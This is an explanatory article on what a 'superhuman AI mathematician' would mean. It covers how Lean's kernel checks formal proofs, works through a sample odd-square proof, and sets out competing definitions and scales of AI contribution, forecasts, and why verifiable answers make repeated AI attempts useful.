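# Superhuman AI mathematicians: what the goal means when proofs can be checked by machine

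## What is the goal, and how can a machine check a proof?

A superhuman AI mathematician is an AI system that can prove theorems human mathematicians cannot. Several companies and university researchers are trying to build one. Mathematics suits this goal better than most intellectual work because people can write a proof in a language so exact that a program can check every step. Readers can then trust the result even if no person could have found it.

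At the Heidelberg Laureate Forum in September 2025, Sanjeev Arora, a theoretical computer scientist at Princeton University, asked his audience to imagine the set of all possible theorems, of which humans have proved only a part. He defined the goal, a superhuman AI mathematician, as one that "can prove more theorems than humans have" (Mols, 2025, *The path to a superhuman AI mathematician*). The most obvious weakness of this definition is that it counts all theorems equally, though some matter far more than others. In the abstract for the talk, *Will There Be a Superhuman AI Mathematician?*, Arora attributed most doubt about the goal to two beliefs, both of which he questioned: that AI cannot get past the human-made data it learned from, and that classical results in logic and computing set a barrier no machine can cross.

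### From Hilbert to the AI laboratories

The idea of mechanising mathematics is about a century old. In the early 1920s the German mathematician David Hilbert proposed to derive all of mathematics from a fixed list of axioms and to prove that the list could never lead to a contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program* describes the plan in detail. Kurt Gödel, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that it could not fully succeed. According to Mols, Arora's point was that a useful idea survived the plan's failure, namely the notion of a proof that a machine can check.

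In the 1950s, programs began to do some of the proving themselves. *AI for Mathematics* (Ju and Dong, 2026) begins with Martin Davis, who programmed a computer to settle statements in an arithmetic with addition but no multiplication. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw then wrote the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in symbolic logic and which many regard as the first AI program. Wen-Tsun Wu later found a way to prove geometry theorems by turning them into systems of algebraic equations. Most such programs stalled on longer proofs, because the number of possible chains of steps grows exponentially with their length.

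Machine learning offered a way to guess which steps were worth trying. Most current systems are built on a language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It plans, calls a search engine or a proof checker, reads the result and tries again. Developers improve both models and agents through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts it to make rewarded attempts more likely.

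Some groups state the aim openly. The startup Harmonic bills its system Aristotle as a "mathematical superintelligence", and another startup, Axiom, set out to build a "quantitative super-intelligence". Aristotle was released and Axiom launched in October 2025, according to a history of the field kept by the Lean FRO, a non-profit that develops the proof-checking software Lean. Thang Luong, who heads Google DeepMind's Superhuman Reasoning team, told the journal *Nature* that he hoped AI and mathematicians could jointly win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, by perhaps 2030. In the same article, Castelvecchi (2026) reported that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI and others think it is only a matter of time before AI equals and then surpasses the greatest mathematicians.

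Anthropic has announced new results about the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers. It has also used its Claude models to write machine-checkable versions of proofs that people had already found. The startup Math Inc. used its system Gauss to do the same for the densest packing of spheres in 24 dimensions. Researchers at Princeton built Gödel Prover V2, a model that writes proofs in Lean. Princeton University's *How could a Superhuman AI mathematician come about?*, the abstract of another talk, presents that work as evidence on the wider question of whether an AI can outdo the experts who supplied its training data.

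### Axioms, theorems and proofs

An axiom is a statement that mathematicians accept without proof as a starting point. A theorem is a statement that somebody has proved from the axioms. A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians suspect is true but nobody has proved. Pierre de Fermat's claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2 was in effect a conjecture from about 1637 until Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995.

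Hilbert also gave an exact definition of a proof, which *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) restates. A proof is a finite list of formal statements A₁, …, Aₙ. Each entry Aᵢ must be an axiom of the system or follow from two earlier entries, Aⱼ and "Aⱼ implies Aᵢ". The last entry is the theorem. For example, if a list already contains "7 is odd" and "if 7 is odd, then 49 is odd", the next entry may be "49 is odd".

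Checking such a list doesn't require understanding the statements. For each line, a program looks for a matching axiom or for two earlier lines from which it directly follows. Even a crude program that tries every pair of earlier lines makes only about n³/3 comparisons for a list of n lines. For a thousand lines, that is about 330 million comparisons, which an ordinary computer can make in a few seconds.

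Almost nobody writes mathematics this way, and Nesterov knows of no mathematician who has tried to submit an article in Hilbert's system. Papers contain natural-language proofs, meaning proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. For example, a proof that the square of an odd number is odd might read: let n = 2m + 1; then n² = 4m² + 4m + 1 = 2(2m² + 2m) + 1, which is odd. A competent reader accepts this at once and fills in the omitted rules of algebra without noticing. The gaps are larger in long proofs at the frontier of a subject, and referees have to judge whether each one can be filled.

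They sometimes judge wrongly. Ju and Dong recall a 1994 article in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, on the Busemann–Petty problem, which concerns the volumes of convex bodies. The article gave a negative answer in dimensions four and above, but a 1999 paper proved that the answer in dimension four is positive. Another *Annals* paper, from 2004, was not retracted until 2023, though a counterexample to its main result had appeared in 2006.

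*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one in which every step has been checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such a proof leaves no gaps for a referee to judge. A person could in principle check one by hand, but there are so many steps that mathematicians use a proof assistant, software in which people write formal proofs and a computer checks them.

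### How Lean works

Proof assistants such as Mizar, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq) have existed for decades. Mathematicians and AI companies now mostly use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began in 2013 while at Microsoft Research. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) attributes Lean's popularity partly to the way it lets strangers work on a large proof together without having to trust one another's work. One person lays out the structure and others fill in the pieces.

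A theorem in Lean consists mainly of a formal statement, which is the claim written in Lean's language, and a proof, which is usually a script of commands called tactics. At every point Lean displays the goal, meaning what remains to be shown, and each tactic replaces the goal with something simpler until nothing is left. Tactics range from single small steps to elaborate automatic searches.

Lean then turns the script into a proof term, a single expression in a much smaller core language with every step spelled out. The official Lean manual's chapter *Elaboration and Compilation* calls this translation elaboration. The kernel, a small program at the centre of the system, then accepts or rejects the term.

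The kernel can do this because Lean's core language treats statements as types. Programmers use types to sort data. For example, 7 is an object of the type "natural number". In Lean, the statement "7 is odd" is also a type, and an object of that type is a proof that 7 is odd. Checking a proof is therefore a routine check that an object has its declared type. According to ammkrn's *Type Checking in Lean 4*, an online guide to writing a checker, the kernel works out which statement the proof term proves and compares it with the statement the user wrote. If the two agree after the kernel unfolds the definitions in them, the kernel accepts the proof.

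This division of labour means that nobody has to trust the tactics. A faulty tactic may produce a faulty term, but the kernel will reject it, so according to the Lean reference manual such bugs do not threaten soundness. Nor does anyone have to trust the author of the script, whether a professor or a language model. Users have to trust only Lean's logic, the kernel's code, and the computer that runs it. Programmers have written independent versions of the kernel, so that one can check another. ammkrn thinks that writing a new one takes more than an afternoon but is within an amateur's reach.

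Lean's logic has three standard axioms. The first lets a user treat two statements as equal if each implies the other. The second lets a user pick an element from any nonempty collection. The third lets a user treat different objects as the same once they have been declared equivalent. Users may add their own axioms, but this is risky because a false axiom can make any statement provable. Lean therefore tracks the axioms behind each proof, as Lean's *Axioms* explains, and anyone can print the list.

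Hardly anyone writes a formal proof from the axioms alone. Mathlib, Lean's shared library, held more than 250,000 theorems and 120,000 definitions in December 2025, by Ju and Dong's count. A new proof can cite any of these theorems, and a formal statement can use the library's definitions of prime numbers, continuous functions or vector spaces. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) gives Mathlib as the main reason for choosing Lean over its rivals.

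### A small example

The theorem about odd squares takes six lines. This version comes from a talk by de Moura, with some names changed for readability:

```
def odd (a : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, a = 2 * k + 1

theorem odd_square (n : Nat) : odd n → odd (n * n) := by
  intro ⟨m, h⟩
  simp [h, odd]
  exists 2 * m * m + 2 * m
  lia
```

The line that begins with `def` defines "a is odd" to mean that a equals 2k + 1 for some natural number k (the symbol ∃ means "there exists"). The next line names the theorem, introduces a natural number n and formally states that if n is odd, then n times n is odd. The word `by` begins the script, whose four tactics change the goal as follows.

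| Tactic | What remains to be shown afterwards |
|---|---|
| `intro ⟨m, h⟩` | n * n is odd, given a number m and the fact h that n = 2 * m + 1 |
| `simp [h, odd]` | there is a k with (2 * m + 1) * (2 * m + 1) = 2 * k + 1 |
| `exists 2 * m * m + 2 * m` | (2 * m + 1) * (2 * m + 1) = 2 * (2 * m * m + 2 * m) + 1 |
| `lia` | nothing |

The `intro` line assumes that n is odd and introduces a number m such that n = 2m + 1. The `simp` line substitutes 2m + 1 for n and replaces "odd" with its definition. The `exists` line supplies the k that the goal requires. This leaves only an equation, and `lia`, an automatic procedure for whole-number arithmetic, proves it. For n = 7, m is 3 and the proposed k is 24, and 49 = 2 × 24 + 1.

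The resulting proof term is, in outline, a function. It takes a number m and a proof that n = 2m + 1, and returns the number 2m² + 2m and a proof that n² is twice that number plus one. The kernel confirms that the function always returns what the formal statement requires. de Moura also shows a failed proof that 3 is odd, which uses 2 as the value of k. Lean rejects it because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5, not 3.

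The kernel's check doesn't use the tactic script or the theorem's name, and it doesn't test whether `odd` means what people mean by "odd". Suppose someone had mistakenly typed a = 2 * k in the definition. With a small change to the `exists` line, the script would still go through, and the kernel would accept, under the name `odd_square`, a correct proof that the square of an even number is even. The check also doesn't measure whether a theorem is worth having. Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, as the mathematician Alex Kontorovich remarked to the Simons Foundation, but that result is of no interest. A successful check can also mislead in subtler ways, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends further tests before anyone relies on Lean code that an AI has written.

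### Translating, checking and finding

Until recently the main obstacle to formal proof was the labour of writing it. A formal proof must include the obvious steps that human authors skip, and it can build only on mathematics that somebody has already formalised, rather than on centuries of published work. In the Liquid Tensor Experiment, Johan Commelin's team took around 18 months to check a theorem by Peter Scholze that Scholze himself had doubts about.

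In autoformalisation, an AI system does this work by translating natural-language mathematics into a formal language. In September 2025 Arora said that people still did the rewriting but AI would do it "very soon". A year later the blog Computational Complexity (2026) observed that nobody needs to write Lean code by hand any more. Taylor now uses AI to verify his papers in Lean and has published instructions for colleagues who want to do the same.

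The largest case so far is Fermat's Last Theorem, for which Wiles's published proof filled 129 pages. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents, with only occasional instructions from a researcher, wrote a complete formal proof in 11 days. The formal proof has 13 million lines of Lean, over five times the size of Mathlib, and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems.

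Claude followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument for that proof, so the verification was new but the discovery was not. The theorem's history shows how different finding a proof is from checking one. After a large prize was announced in 1908, 621 incorrect proofs appeared within a year. Wiles presented his own proof in June 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, and Wiles needed a year to find a way around it. A kernel can reject an incomplete formal proof without months of expert reading, but it doesn't show how to repair the gap.

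The odd-square example shows a little of the difference between finding a proof and checking one. Three of its four tactics are routine, but for the `exists` line somebody has to come up with 2m² + 2m, and the kernel only confirms that the choice works. A little algebra gives the answer here, but in general a prover has many possible moves at each step. With 50 to choose from, there are 50¹⁰, or about 10¹⁷, different scripts of ten steps. A computer that checked a million of them every second would need roughly 3,000 years to check them all.

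## What would count as superhuman in mathematics?

A program of a few lines would satisfy Arora's definition of a superhuman AI mathematician, which requires only that a system prove more theorems than humans have. The program prints 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 3 = 4, and so on without end. Each line is a theorem with a short formal proof. At a million lines a second, the program would pass Mathlib's 250,000 theorems in a quarter of a second. If the world's journals held a hundred million theorems, it would pass that number in under two minutes.

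The number of theorems proved is still a poor measure if we require the statements to be more complicated. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026) give an example they call silly in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*. Joining every pair of k provable statements with "and" yields k² new theorems, ignoring small factors. Repeating this yields k⁴, then k⁸, and after j rounds k raised to the power 2ʲ. Five rounds turn ten statements into about 10³² theorems that nobody would want to read.

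A useful definition therefore has to weigh difficulty and significance, neither of which a kernel assesses. Barkeshli and colleagues try to weigh both in a list of ten criteria for a machine that discovers mathematics on its own. A theorem counts as new only if it is hard to prove from what the machine already knows. The machine must also pick out a few of its results as interesting and give reasons, for example that a theorem shortens many other proofs. People or separate tests must then confirm the choice.

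Difficulty alone is hard to measure. One possible measure is how long people take to solve a problem, but Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, that he doesn't much like it. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, the best competitors have about an hour and a half per problem. Litt said many professional mathematicians would need longer, partly because they wouldn't have the motivation of a contest.

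### What no system can do

A definition of superhuman mathematics can't require a system to settle every mathematical question. Gödel showed in 1931 that if a set of axioms is consistent, strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and simple enough for a program to list, then some statements can be neither proved nor refuted from it. In 1936 Church and Turing each showed that no program can correctly determine, for every statement, whether it is provable.

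These results limit machines less than people sometimes suppose. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, points out that an algorithm can still find a proof of every provable statement. It writes out every string of symbols in order of length and runs a proof checker on each. The algorithm reaches a proof in finite time if one exists. Otherwise it may run forever, and an observer can't tell at any point whether a proof is still to come.

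A program searching for a proof cannot calculate from the statement's length when it is safe to give up. Suppose there were a computable function b such that every provable statement of n symbols had a proof of at most b(n) symbols. A program could then take any statement, compute b(n), and check every string up to that length, since there are only finitely many. It would answer "provable" if one of them proved the statement and "not provable" otherwise. The second answer would also be correct, because any provable statement would have a proof among those strings. But Church and Turing showed that no program can always stop with the correct answer, so no such function exists.

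For any computable function f, however fast it grows, some provable statement of length n has no proof of length f(n) or less. A one-line theorem may have no proof short enough to write down in the observable universe. This limit applies to people as much as to machines, and it has mostly not stopped mathematicians. As *Machine-Learning Mathematical Structures* (2021) puts it, undecidable statements do not preclude the search for the vast number of provable ones.

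With unlimited time, the brute-force algorithm would find every theorem that humans have formally proved, and all the others. In practice it is useless, because it would have to try more strings than there are atoms in the observable universe before it reached even the short Lean script for odd squares. "Superhuman" can therefore only describe what a system finds within some limit on time, computing power or money.

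### Comparing machines with people

Chess and Go had a straightforward test for superhuman play. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*), and a later system beat the best human Go player. In both games, the two sides play by the same rules, get a result within hours, and can play again if anyone doubts it. Since a champion has already beaten the other leading players, a machine that reliably beats the champion is very probably better than every human player.

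Like games, mathematics has widely accepted rules. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, the paper that introduced Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) note that mathematicians nearly all agree on the starting points (axioms) and the legal moves (valid deductions). But only a handful of people in the world may be able to judge a solution to a given research problem, and peer review typically takes more than a year. Even when a proof is known to be correct, an outsider may be unable to tell a major advance from a triviality. Mathematics also has no opponent whom a system can play repeatedly, and a problem stops being a fair test once somebody publishes a solution, because later systems may have read it.

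The number theorist Peter Sarnak has proposed a test that comes closer to the conditions of a game. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes this "AlphaZero Test", named after a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. A theorem prover would have to decide the Ramanujan conjecture, a claim about the size of the coefficients of a certain infinite series, from its elementary statement alone, without outside data or theory. Pierre Deligne proved the conjecture in the 1970s using deep results from algebraic geometry, so a system that passed would have had to reinvent such theory or find a way around it. This would be a demanding test of originality, but a system could fail it and still outdo every human with access to the existing literature, which human mathematicians rely on too.

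The closest thing to a match between people and machines is a set of problems that both attempt, where comparing scores could show whether a system is better than the best individual. The IMO works this way, but Litt warned against reading too much into it, because high-quality research takes months or years (recorded in Willison, 2025). The First Proof project uses research problems instead. Working mathematicians from a wide range of fields contribute ten problems at a time, all of which they have solved without the solutions ever appearing online. In the second batch, experts refereed the answers of four AI systems. Tao (2026) reports in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that for seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

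A mathematician had already solved each problem, so even ten out of ten would not have shown that AI could surpass the contributors. But a single system that solved all ten would have outperformed most individual mathematicians, since few could solve research problems in ten different fields.

The meaning of "superhuman" also depends on which human the AI is compared with. An's blog post *Forward looking* sets the bar at the median professional mathematician. A prediction-market question, *Superhuman mathematical problem solving before 2030, assuming no AGI yet?*, sets it much higher. Traders have to consider whether a person with the AI's abilities would be the greatest mathematician of all time, leaving aside skill at choosing questions. The wording is meant to cover an AI that solves a famous open problem yet routinely fails on problems that ordinary mathematicians can do. Such unevenness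 was less of a problem in judging chess programs, because a player who blunders often enough loses the match.

A machine that solves a problem many capable people have tried for decades has done something the whole profession had not managed. OpenAI's model did this in May 2026 when it disproved a 1946 conjecture of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. This standard requires evidence that people really tried the problem. When Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia on 700 problems that a database of Erdős's questions listed as open, they concluded that many had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. One was nearly identical to a problem from a 2012 exam for choosing China's olympiad team. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper had answered another, apparently without its authors noticing.

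How often a system fails also matters. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (July 2026), an overview of a benchmark of unsolved problems, treats the best AI results as proof that AI can make highly significant contributions. It adds that without a fixed list of problems, a "denominator", nobody can tell how common such successes are. People also fail at most of the famous problems they try, so a fair comparison would need solve rates for both AI and people.

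Machines could also be superhuman by being faster or cheaper at the same quality. *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, an online essay, gives the most exact definition of this kind. It defines a "vastly superhuman" system as one that can take a problem and return a formal proof or disproof within a couple of hours, as long as a human mathematician could have found an informal version in about ten years. Ten years of full-time work is roughly 20,000 hours, so the system would be some 10,000 times faster. The system only has to handle questions that a person could have settled, so undecidability is no obstacle, and it could meet the definition without ever proving a theorem beyond human reach. Testing whether a system meets the definition would be hard, since nobody knows which unsolved problems a person would have solved in a decade.

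Costs are easier to observe. Tao puts the computing cost of First Proof's second batch at tens to hundreds of dollars per problem, and Princeton University reports a cost of $20 to $30 per problem for a system that tackles olympiad-level questions. Both are much less than a mathematician's pay for a month of research. But a low cost means little unless the problems are hard, since pocket calculators have done arithmetic faster and more cheaply than people for half a century.

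AI's clearest lead over mathematicians is in breadth of knowledge. Litt told Castelvecchi that AI systems' knowledge of existing mathematics was already superhuman, and that he was puzzled they weren't making big discoveries with it. Feng and colleagues also credit AI models with "superhuman breadth of knowledge", though they found that the models' knowledge of any one subject was much shallower than an expert's. Breadth can lead to new proofs when the right tool comes from a distant field, but a good library also has breadth, so breadth alone is weak evidence that AI surpasses mathematicians.

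A stricter standard is that human help no longer improves the AI's results. *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026), a dialogue about the future of the profession, takes "math is solved" to mean that AI alone can solve any problem that a human and an AI can solve together. Chess went through this stage. In early "centaur" tournaments, each team paired a person with a computer, but the programs soon became so strong that a team tended to lose when its human overruled the computer. Mathematicians could test this in their own field by giving one group of problems to AI alone and a matched group to AI with expert help. The test would show whether people still help, but not whether the problems were worth solving.

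### Google DeepMind's scales of significance and autonomy

Feng and colleagues proposed judging the worth of results with a classification modelled on the Society of Automotive Engineers' levels for self-driving cars. It has two scales, one for how much a result matters and one for how much of it the AI contributed.

The autonomy scale has three levels. Level H results are primarily human, and the AI's part is minor or auxiliary, such as searching the literature or writing a routine proof that the human author could have supplied. Level H also covers cases in which talking to an AI led a person to the key idea but the AI made no real mathematical contribution. Level C results are collaborations in which the human and the AI both contribute something essential. Level A results are essentially autonomous. The AI generates the core mathematics without essential human intervention, though people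 may still pose the question, correct small inaccuracies and write the paper.

The significance scale runs from 0 to 4. The right-hand column shows where Feng and colleagues placed Aletheia's results in February 2026.

| Significance | Criterion | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0: negligible novelty | Suitable for an olympiad or as an exercise for PhD students | A: Erdős problem 652 |
| 1: minor novelty | New, but below the standard of a professional research paper | A: Erdős problem 1051 |
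| 2: publication grade | Publishable in a research journal in good standing | A: formula for eigenweights; C: inequalities for independent sets; H: bounds for robust Markov decision processes |
| 3: major advance | Published in one of the top five general mathematics journals | None |
| 4: landmark breakthrough | Of generational importance, such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | None |

Problem 1051 concerns whether the sums of certain rapidly converging series are irrational. Aletheia solved it alone, but the solution was not enough for a paper. People and AI then generalised the solution together, and Feng and colleagues rated the resulting paper C2.

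The three Level 2 examples in the table differ mainly in who did the essential work. Eigenweights are constants that fix the exact form of a formula in arithmetic geometry. Human researchers had worked out some of them but had no general method. Aletheia found one using algebraic combinatorics, a field those researchers did not know well, and people contributed only the questions and the writing. An independent set is a set of points in a network, no two of which are directly connected. Physicists use independent sets to model gas molecules that repel each other. Aletheia supplied a proof outline and the main ideas for the independent sets example, and two mathematicians turned them into a rigorous proof. Markov decision processes are models of step-by-step decisions under uncertainty. In the paper on these processes, Aletheia improved one part of an argument that people had otherwise built.

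Feng and colleagues deliberately made Level 2 very broad because any finer division would have started arguments about the merits of human work. It covers the great majority of papers that professional mathematicians write, from minor to extremely influential. They therefore warn that an A2 paper doesn't mean AI has reached the level of human mathematicians. Only experts in the relevant field can assign a significance level, even when a program has confirmed that the proof is correct.

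In February 2026 they knew of no autonomous result that came close to Level 3. Three months later OpenAI announced its disproof of Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) quotes Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, as saying that if a human had submitted the result to the *Annals of Mathematics*, he would have recommended acceptance without hesitation. The *Annals* is one of the five journals used to define Level 3.

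The scale still has no level that only a superhuman system could reach. Mathematicians publish Level 3 results every year, and the scale's examples of Level 4 are by Andrew Wiles and Grigori Perelman. A single A3 result would show that an AI had once matched very good human work. To show more than that, a system would have to produce such results faster, more often or in more fields than people do, and the scale doesn't measure any of these.

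*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) takes a similar approach to science in general. It grades autonomy from 0, where AI only performs calculations that people request, to 5, and it asks researchers to report capability, range, reliability and the importance of the discoveries separately. Tao makes the point with a sentence that leaves the details unspecified: some AI tools will, at some expense and with some level of human supervision, accomplish some research tasks in some fields, with some success rate and at some level of quality. Many disputes about whether AI can "do mathematics" are between people who assume different details, such as which tasks count or how much supervision is allowed.

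### Better at the whole job

All these definitions start from a problem that somebody has already posed. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and then joined OpenAI to work on AI safety, has a more ambitious standard. He told Understanding AI, for its article *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, that AI would very shortly be "robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do", which includes asking good questions, inventing definitions and building theories.

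Tao starts with the goal "solve as many unsolved problems as possible" and adds what it leaves out. The solutions have to be correct, so he adds verification. A correct proof may be one that nobody understands, so he adds clear communication. Other mathematicians then have to digest and accept the result, and finally work it into the standard theory of the subject. A machine could be far better than people at solving problems and verifying the solutions without doing the rest.

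Evidence from mid-2026 suggested that AI was bad at posing mathematical questions. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a leading advocate of Lean, told Roytburg that machines were "abysmal" at it, and that the questions they produced were boring, obviously true or obviously false. Klainerman argues that the creative core of mathematics lies in new concepts and theories, and that solving famous problems doesn't show AI can supply them. Tsimerman is unimpressed by this kind of objection. He told Understanding AI that people once said AI would never do mathematics, and later said it would manage contests but never research.

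A definition based on the whole job can also shift as machines improve. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg predicted in 2014 that if machines took over much of what counts as research, mathematicians would reclassify it as "computation". On that view, AI could never overtake mathematicians, because whatever it did well would no longer count as mathematics. Tsimerman's wording avoids this problem because "currently" ties the definition to the job as it stood in 2026.

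### Predictions and how they fared

Forecasts that machines would overtake mathematicians predate the systems that now make them plausible. A 1998 paper, *WZ Theory, Chapter II*, predicted that computers would eventually do all the "serious" mathematics and that human mathematics would become a sport. The prediction could not be refuted because it had no date.

Christian Szegedy, then a researcher at Google, predicted that computers, having already beaten humans at chess and Go, "will beat us in finding and proving new theorems by 2030", according to *Machine-Learning Mathematical Structures* (January 2021). By November 2026, it was clear, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50*, that AI could solve problems, even open ones, faster than humans. Whether it could also create new problems, conjectures and fields remained in doubt. Szegedy's forecast is well on course if "finding" theorems means finding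 proofs of stated problems, but undecided if it includes coming up with the statements.

Cautious forecasts did worse. In March 2025 Litt bet a colleague that there was only a 25 per cent chance of AI writing a paper at the level of the best human mathematicians by 2030. A year later he wrote, "I now expect to lose this bet" (New Scientist, 2026). In July 2025, after AI systems had reached gold-medal standard at the IMO, he asked whether an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not." He allowed that the obstacles might soon fall, and his answer was reasonable given what anyone could see in 2025. By October 2026 Klainerman listed the hypothesis among the famous problems on which breakthroughs had been claimed in AI-generated work. Hugo Duminil-Copin, another Fields medallist, changed his assessment even faster. *From Solvers to Research*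 records that, in an interview published in December 2025, he described AI as useful mainly for writing and transcription. By August 2026 he reported that the best models surpassed him on some tasks.

After the 2025 olympiad, the essay that defined "vastly superhuman" by a couple of hours against ten years called such a system a serious possibility within four to eight years, so roughly 2029 to 2033. Tsimerman made a bolder forecast in July 2026, when he expected that "AI will be better than mathematicians at doing math within two years" (Quanta Magazine, quoted in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, 2026). Klainerman called Tsimerman's predictions irresponsible, particularly because they demoralise young mathematicians, and objected that they treat mathematics as a closed system of existing fields and open problems.

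An's forecast, which has the earliest deadline, is that by the end of 2026 AI systems will both write and check research-level proofs in natural language better than the median professional mathematician. An wanted the forecast to be testable. To test it properly, somebody would have to recruit a representative sample of mathematicians, give them and the machines the same unpublished problems, and have experts grade the answers without knowing who wrote which.

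## Why does it matter that answers can be checked?

Multiplying two large numbers is much easier than recovering them from their product. In 1876 the French mathematician Édouard Lucas showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1, a 21-digit number, is not prime, but he couldn't find its factors. Frank Nelson Cole presented them to the American Mathematical Society in October 1903. Without speaking, he worked out 2⁶⁷ − 1 on one side of the blackboard, multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 on the other, and sat down when the results agreed. He later said finding the factors had taken him "three years of Sundays".

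The gap between finding an answer and checking it is wider for larger numbers. In September 2026 Stephen Weis used Claude to help factor RSA-896, a 270-digit number set as a public challenge. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), the work took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (one GPU-year is a graphics processor running for a year). Weis's *RSA-896* (2026) prints both factors, which have 135 digits each. Multiplying them by the school method takes about 18,000 single-digit multiplications, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. A reader can check the last three digits by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, 919 × 489 is 449,391, and RSA-896 ends in 391.

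The person checking doesn't need to know where the factors came from. When the engineer Eric Lu posted a 130-digit factor of a smaller challenge number, RSA-260, he said almost nothing about his method except that he had used pencil and paper, which may have been a joke. Hall pointed out in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* that anyone could confirm the result with one division.

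Nobody has proved that factoring has to be hard. With the best known methods, factoring a number is slower than checking the factors, but a better method could close that gap. In November 2026 there were rumours that OpenAI or Anthropic had found a way to factor in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of digits. The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) reported no public confirmation as of 25 November. The general question is whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. This is roughly the P versus NP problem, which is still open.

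Proofs are also harder to find than to check, since most of the scripts a prover could try lead nowhere. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. It shows that the flow can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that about ten thousand agents took 88 hours to find the proof, and that writing it in Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. Mathematicians had not finished reviewing the 166-page report later that month.

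### How a weak verifier can certify a strong prover

A verifier is anything that accepts or rejects a proposed answer. Lean's kernel is a verifier that can't find even the proof about odd squares, yet it can certify theorems that no person has been able to prove. It only has to confirm that each step follows the rules, and the ingenuity of a proof doesn't make its individual steps harder to confirm.

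An extreme case came in October 2026, within a day of the release of AI proofs refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. *Deterministic Factoring in Time N^{o(1)}* (Rousseau, 2026) used the method behind those proofs to show that a computer can find the smallest prime factor of any number N, without relying on chance, in a time that grows more slowly than any fixed power of N. The best previous guarantee for such a method was roughly N to the power 1/5. The formal proof is about 35,000 lines long, and Rousseau posted it without a human-readable explanation. But the formal statement is only 13 lines long and uses no definitions from outside Mathlib, so a reader who understands those lines can know that the theorem is true without knowing why.

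Most intellectual work can't be checked the way a proof or a pair of factors can. The AI researcher Jason Wei collected examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. Strategy is at least as hard to check, because a company or an army follows one plan in one set of circumstances and never learns how the alternatives would have turned out. Researchers may have to spend five years on a topic to learn whether it deserved the time, and even then a good outcome may have been luck. In such cases, a judge who knows less than the author can't check the work in small steps and can only say whether the whole is persuasive, and a stronger author may also be better at persuading.

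In mathematics, too, checking an answer isn't always easier than finding it. Wei notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. He also gives the example of finding the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven hexagons of side one, a problem that Google's AlphaEvolve worked on. A program can quickly check that a proposed arrangement fits and beats the previous record, but showing that no smaller hexagon would work requires a proof.

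### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose that an AI system has probability p of proving a theorem each time it tries, and that the attempts are independent, so the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. At least one therefore succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If the chance p that an attempt succeeds is 0.001, a single attempt will almost certainly fail. But the chance that 5,000 independent attempts all fail is 0.999 to the power 5,000, or about 0.0067, so a system that tries 5,000 times has about a 99.3 per cent chance of at least one success.

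This is only useful if somebody can pick out the success. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer but also accepts a share f of the wrong ones, its false-acceptance rate. Right answers that pass make up a share p of all attempts, and wrong answers that pass make up (1 − p)f. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

A verifier with f = 0.01 rejects 99 per cent of wrong answers. At p = 0.001, 5,000 attempts contain on average five right answers and 4,995 wrong ones, and the verifier accepts about 50 of the wrong ones. Only about 9 per cent of the accepted answers are therefore right. More attempts don't raise this share, because the numbers of right and wrong answers accepted grow in proportion.

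| Wrong answers accepted (f) | Accepted answers that are right, for p = 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% |

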